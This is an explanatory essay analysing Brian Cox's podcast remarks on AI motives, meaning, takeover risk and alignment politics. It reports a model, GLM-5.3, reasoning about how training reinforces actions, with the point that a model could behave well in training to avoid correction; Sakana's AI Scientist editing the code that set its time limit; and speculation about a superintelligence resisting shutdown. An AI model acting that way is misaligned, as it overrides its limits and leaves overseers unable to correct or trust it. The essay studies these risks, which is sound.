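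A similar calculation produces a kind of curiosity. If one of ten drugs works, a machine that picks without testing has a 10% chance of being right. A test that narrows the choice to five raises the chance to 20%, so a machine whose only goal is to find the drug will also seek the test. It won't seek knowledge about black holes, though, unless they have some bearing on the drug. Cox calls the Crick Institute "a temple to curiosity", and he plainly means curiosity for its own sake, which instrumental convergence doesn't predict machines would have.

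Cox is therefore about half right. A wish to survive needn't come from evolution, but it doesn't come from intelligence alone, since the argument starts with a machine that already has a goal. Bostrom's paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence doesn't determine a machine's goals, so Rogan's superintelligence that wants nothing is possible. But companies build AI to carry out tasks, and a system that pursues tasks has the goals the argument requires.

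Rogan could still say that this isn't really wanting. O'Connor made that argument at the Crick when he said that a being without pleasure or pain can't have preferences. On that view, a machine that resists being switched off may want nothing, just as a chess program can play to win without caring about the result. Whether the machine really wants anything matters a great deal for how we ought to treat it, but makes little difference to how hard it is to switch off.

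*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from a real system. It describes transcripts of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, from standard tests of behaviour run by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Occasionally the model reasoned about how its actions might shape future models, although the tests hadn't mentioned training or future models. In some cases it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced in training and become more likely later, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

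The behaviour resembles another tendency on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists, which is that agents protect their goals from being changed. If an agent's goals change, it will probably do less to achieve its current ones. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting, so this wasn't a rebellion. But a model with bad goals could reason the same way, behave well during training to avoid being corrected, and act on those goals afterwards.

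This counts against the strong version of Rogan's view, because GLM-5.3 has no biology and nobody had asked it to think about its future. But it learned from text written by people, who often worry about their own futures. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, because the model learned to reason about what would earn the reward. If so, training may do for machines some of what evolution did for animals. That would support Rogan's idea that motives need a history of selection, but undermine his conclusion that machines would lack motives. The transcripts don't show whether the model feels anything, and they are not evidence that it wants to survive.

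### The being that knew everything

Later in the 2024 episode, between about 57 and 66 minutes, Cox considers a being that knows everything. He thinks it would find existence pointless, because hope and curiosity both depend on not knowing some things.

Cox is right at least about instrumental curiosity. Once the machine in the drug example knows which drug works, it gains nothing from another test. But a being with complete knowledge could still have plenty to do, because knowing how to cure a disease doesn't cure it. It might also enjoy things it already knows, as people do when they reread novels whose endings they remember or listen to music they know by heart. Cox may be generalizing from what would make existence pointless for a physicist.

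Rogan's own view that desire comes from biology suggests another answer. A machine without desires wouldn't be bored or disappointed by knowing everything, because boredom and disappointment are themselves frustrated desires.

Cox's worry is also hard to reconcile with the idea he took from Deutsch, that knowledge has no fixed limit. If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence could know vastly more than we do and still have as much left to learn, so it might never reach the point at which Cox thinks existence would lose its interest.

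### Could machines inherit the "island of meaning"?

About 22 minutes into the episode, Cox says that meaning comes from "complex biological systems". Some 40 minutes later, he suggests that it may belong to any intelligent system. The difference matters for his warning to world leaders about the "island of meaning". If machines replaced humanity and spread between the stars, the galaxy would lose meaning on the first view, but on the second the machines would carry it further than humans ever could.

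The second statement fits better with the rest of what he believes. He sees no fundamental difference between silicon intelligence and ours, and the first statement may just describe the only examples we have. But "intelligent" is probably the wrong word. If meaning depends on somebody finding things meaningful, as he says, it probably requires conscious experience. Seth's distinction between intelligence and consciousness allows for a machine civilisation that builds telescopes and explains black holes without anyone finding any of it interesting. Such a civilisation would be intelligent, but Cox would probably not regard it as a worthy successor.

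Cox therefore needs to know whether the machines would be conscious. Fleming thinks they could be, if they had the right abilities. Seth thinks they almost certainly wouldn't be, so losing humanity would mean losing everything that Cox was asking the politicians to protect. Since nobody can yet say who is right, even someone who shares Cox's hunch about silicon would be reckless to count on machines to preserve meaning after we are gone.

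## Does Cox think AI threatens humanity?

Cox thinks AI threatens humanity only indirectly, as one of several powerful technologies that badly governed societies could mishandle. He doesn't describe machines turning against the people who made them. In 2024, he said he might be relieved if people were no longer the most intelligent things on the planet. His main fear is that people will acquire enormous power before they have learned to govern themselves as a planet.

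### Before 2024

A short video called "Is Brian Cox Scared of Artificial Intelligence?" shows that the subject came up with Rogan early on. A re-upload of the clip is labeled 2022, so if the label is right, the clip comes from the 2015 or 2019 episode. The 2019 episode seems more likely because it is closer in time, but that is a guess. The title is only a question, so it is not evidence that Cox was ever frightened of AI.

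By then he was also presenting public events on the subject. The Royal Society's *Brian Cox presents Science Matters* (2017) invited people to ask whether they should worry about an AI taking over the world or about "bigger and more imminent challenges" from machine learning. The wording is probably the Society's, but Cox has since leaned towards the second concern. On The Infinite Monkey Cage, he and his guests discussed whether science could solve humanity's biggest problems, including AI. Cox's later interviews suggest he thinks we are already good at the scientific part of solving them.

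### "Quite relieved"

About 48 minutes into the 2024 episode, Rogan imagines people finding chimpanzees with a nuclear bomb. He says we would step in, and that something far more intelligent than us might feel the same way about our bombs. Cox responds by asking what it will be like when we are no longer the smartest things on the planet, which might be only a few years away. He says he might be "quite relieved", because he isn't sure that machines could make as big a mess of things as people are making.

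The transcripts differ on whether Cox said that he himself wasn't worried about AI becoming more intelligent than us. In Speak's version of The Joe Rogan Experience, he is recalling a conversation with somebody, and "they said" they weren't worried. In another version, Cox is describing his own view. The quote therefore needs checking against the recording before it is attributed to him. The relief is easier to attribute to him, because he goes on to defend it.

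Rogan then describes a government run by a superintelligence that would immediately end poverty, give everyone clean water and electricity, remove harmful additives from food, stop overfishing, and get rid of nuclear weapons and dictators. Cox says he has had the same thought. He probably also calls the idea utopian. Speak's software attributes those words to Rogan, but they continue Cox's sentence. Cox then asks how it could be worse and says it could be "significantly better".

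Cox may be partly joking, since this is a comedian's podcast and the remark is as much a complaint about people as a prediction about machines. But he says "honestly" when he agrees with Rogan, and he doesn't object to the idea at first, so it is worth examining as an argument.

### How could it be worse?

The obvious danger is that everyone could die. People have governed the Earth badly, with wars and famines that killed tens of millions, but the survivors have always been able to rebuild. Bad governments also fall, and dictators grow old. A superintelligence with the wrong aims wouldn't age, and it would have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, so a mistake about who should govern might be impossible to correct.

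Rogan's chimpanzee analogy isn't very reassuring either. People would probably take the bomb away from the chimpanzees, if only for their own safety. But people have also cut down the forests where chimpanzees live and hunted them for meat, and the species is now endangered. People did this for timber, farmland or food, rarely out of hatred, and the animals couldn't stop them.

Even so, relief could be reasonable if human government is dangerous enough. Suppose, for illustration, that human government has a 10% chance of ending civilisation each century, and that a superintelligence safely in charge would remove that danger completely, but that handing over power has a 50% chance of killing everyone. If people kept control, civilisation would have a 90% chance of surviving one century and a 53% chance of surviving six. It would take until the seventh century for its chances to fall below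 the 50% it would have had by handing over power at the start.

People could also wait before handing over power. If civilisation had a 90% chance of surviving a century's wait, and people used that time to reduce the risk of the handover from 50% to 10%, its overall chance of survival would be 81%, compared with 50% if they handed over power immediately. In his argument, Cox compares people with machines but doesn't address how dangerous the change from one to the other would be, and the answer depends largely on that.

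Cox and Rogan also talk about future AIs as our "descendants", which might make an AI takeover seem more like a succession than a catastrophe. The comparison leaves out the possibility that AIs would kill us, and nobody knows whether they would be conscious.

### Does intelligence bring good aims?

Rogan's ideal ruler is "completely" objective and free of ideology, and he seems to assume that such a machine would want to help people. Under the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defended, an intelligent machine need not want this. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could excel at all of these and want only to calculate the digits of pi. It might know more about human suffering than any doctor without wanting to reduce it.

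Bostrom argued that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to be moved by moral truths, even if those truths would move any fully rational being. This was his answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. On a smaller scale, a successful fraudster may understand exactly how much his victims will suffer and use that understanding to choose them.

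The thesis, however, is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Companies try to shape an AI's goals by training language models on human writing and then rewarding them for being helpful and honest, which might produce something much kinder than a machine whose goal is to calculate pi. Cox's hope could therefore turn out to be right, but that would be because the training had worked, which we couldn't infer from the machine's intelligence alone.

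Rogan says that people interfere with AI, citing Google's image generator, which had produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers earlier that year. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for requests where this made no sense. Rogan concludes that an AI ought to be free of such interference. But a system without the tuning wouldn't be neutral, because it would still reproduce any prejudices in the pictures and captions it had learned from, so leaving it untuned is also a decision about how it should behave.

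Rogan then says that an AI that isn't objective would just be a "superpower" for whoever controls it, and that its owner could, for example, use it to ban abortion. Cox agrees, and adds that defining what is "best" is a moral decision that we make. This counts against what he said a few minutes earlier, because if people have to decide what is best, a superintelligence can't resolve our disagreements about it and would only carry out somebody's answer.

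Rogan wants the machine to provide healthy food for everyone immediately and to stop people draining the oceans of fish. These aims may conflict in places where people depend on fish. A superintelligence might find a way to achieve both, but if it couldn't, somebody would have to decide how much hunger to accept to protect fish stocks.

Solving the alignment problem means both choosing the aims and getting the machine to pursue them. Rogan had mentioned a case relevant to the second part earlier in the conversation, when he said that an AI working under a time limit had given itself more time. He was probably thinking of The AI Scientist, a research system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its makers reported in August 2024 that when its experiments ran too long, it sometimes tried to edit the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The makers knew what they wanted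 and there was no moral disagreement about it, but the program still tried to complete the task in a way they hadn't intended.

Cox doesn't pursue either half of the problem. Rogan replies that a superintelligence could at least distribute resources more sensibly, and Cox responds by talking about Robert Zubrin, whose name the transcript gives as "Robert Bryden". Zubrin argues that people fight over resources and that space has an unlimited supply. Less than two minutes after discussing who decides what is best, Cox and Rogan are talking about planets made of diamond. Cox doesn't discuss alignment in the 2025 interview either.

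### The danger Cox puts first

From about 1:43:00 to 1:55:00 in the 2024 episode, Cox discusses what does frighten him. He says that humanity is at a "fork in the road" and compares the instability of the present with the 1930s. The comparison is alarming because several of today's rivals have nuclear weapons, which no country had in 1939. He also cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and who feared that humanity's know-how had exceeded its wisdom.

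A year later, in the interview that Breaking Banks rebroadcast, Cox told King much the same thing about technology in general. He worried that our technical and creative abilities are "running ahead of our political abilities". He pointed out that AI and the other technologies he had in mind aren't confined by borders, and that nature works the same way regardless of anyone's politics.

He was more specific here, expecting AI to change the employment market and wondering whether governments should tax the labour of robots. He said that our societies date from before AI and robotics, and in some ways almost from before the internet, since we still can't deal with the effects of social media. These are serious problems of adjustment, but a society could handle them badly for years without dying out.

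Cox found some comfort in the idea that the main dangers are political. If astronomers spotted an enormous comet heading for Earth today, he said, nobody could do anything about it. He saw no threat of that kind at the moment. The threats he did see came from how people deal with one another, so he thought people should be able to solve them. He added, more than once, that this might be naive, and that an expert on history and politics might tell him that politics is harder than quantum mechanics.

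Oppenheimer's experience suggests that the expert would have a point. In 1946 he helped to draft a plan for an international authority that would control uranium mines and the most dangerous nuclear plants. The Soviet Union rejected the version that the United States took to the United Nations, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The physicists understood the danger and had proposed a remedy, but governments didn't trust one another enough to adopt it. Still, although politics didn't remove the danger, it has helped to contain it so far. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine have them today.

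Cox hopes that space will teach countries to cooperate, because satellites pass over everybody's territory and need some traffic control. He told King that the choice would be "make or break", and offered the International Space Station as a model. The station's first part launched in 1998, after the Cold War. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a better example, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed during the Cold War not to put nuclear weapons into orbit. But both already had missiles that could reach the other's cities from the ground, so they gave up little. Governments that expect AI to bring them wealth and military power would give up much more by holding back.

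### Is alignment a political problem?

Cox distinguishes natural dangers from those that people create for one another. A misaligned superintelligence doesn't fit neatly into either group. It resembles a natural danger such as a comet because people might not know how to control it even if the whole world agreed politically. But unlike a comet, it would exist only if people built it, and they could agree not to.

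The best argument for Cox's emphasis on politics is that competition can discourage companies from testing their AI thoroughly. For example, two companies might each be able to halve the chance of a disaster by testing their AI for another year. If only one does, it loses its customers and the other releases its system anyway. Both might prefer a rule that made them wait, but neither can impose it on the other, and if they are in different countries, no single government can impose it on both. Better testing methods wouldn't help much if no company had time to use them.

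Politics would still matter even if engineers solved the technical problem. An AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would be very dangerous in the hands of a dictator, and would be the "superpower" that Rogan described. Cox's remark that people decide what is best raises the question of which people decide, which technical research can't answer.

Cox wants politics to catch up with science, but his account still overlooks a gap in the science, which is how to check whether a superintelligence has the aims people intended. Oppenheimer's bombs had no aims, so wise leaders could have made them safe by leaving them alone. With a superintelligence, even wise leaders with good intentions would need a way to check its aims. If nobody could do that, the wise decision might be not to build it.

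### How soon is "a few years"?

Cox has never claimed to know when any of this will happen. Earlier in the 2024 episode he said AGI might be fifty years away, so "a few years" was the early end of a very wide range. He told The Guardian in April 2026 that AI was "both exciting and potentially a problem", which is more cautious than the relief he expressed to Rogan but far from alarmed.

Measurements since 2024 favour the early end of the range. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that time horizons on the organisation's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was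 about an hour in March 2025. Public models have now reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

If that rate continued, the time horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028, four years after Cox spoke to Rogan. The trend could slow down or speed up, so these dates illustrate the pace and are not a forecast.

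METR also found that the models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, so "a few years" was about right for that kind of work. Being the smartest thing on the planet would require much more, including good judgement where nobody can check the answer. METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. The models are also improving on tasks that are harder to score, but they still fail half of their longest assignments and are not yet ready to replace a government.

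The pace of AI development makes Cox's worry about politics more convincing and his optimism less so. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If machines overtake people within a few years of 2024, governments will have far less time to agree on what to do about them.
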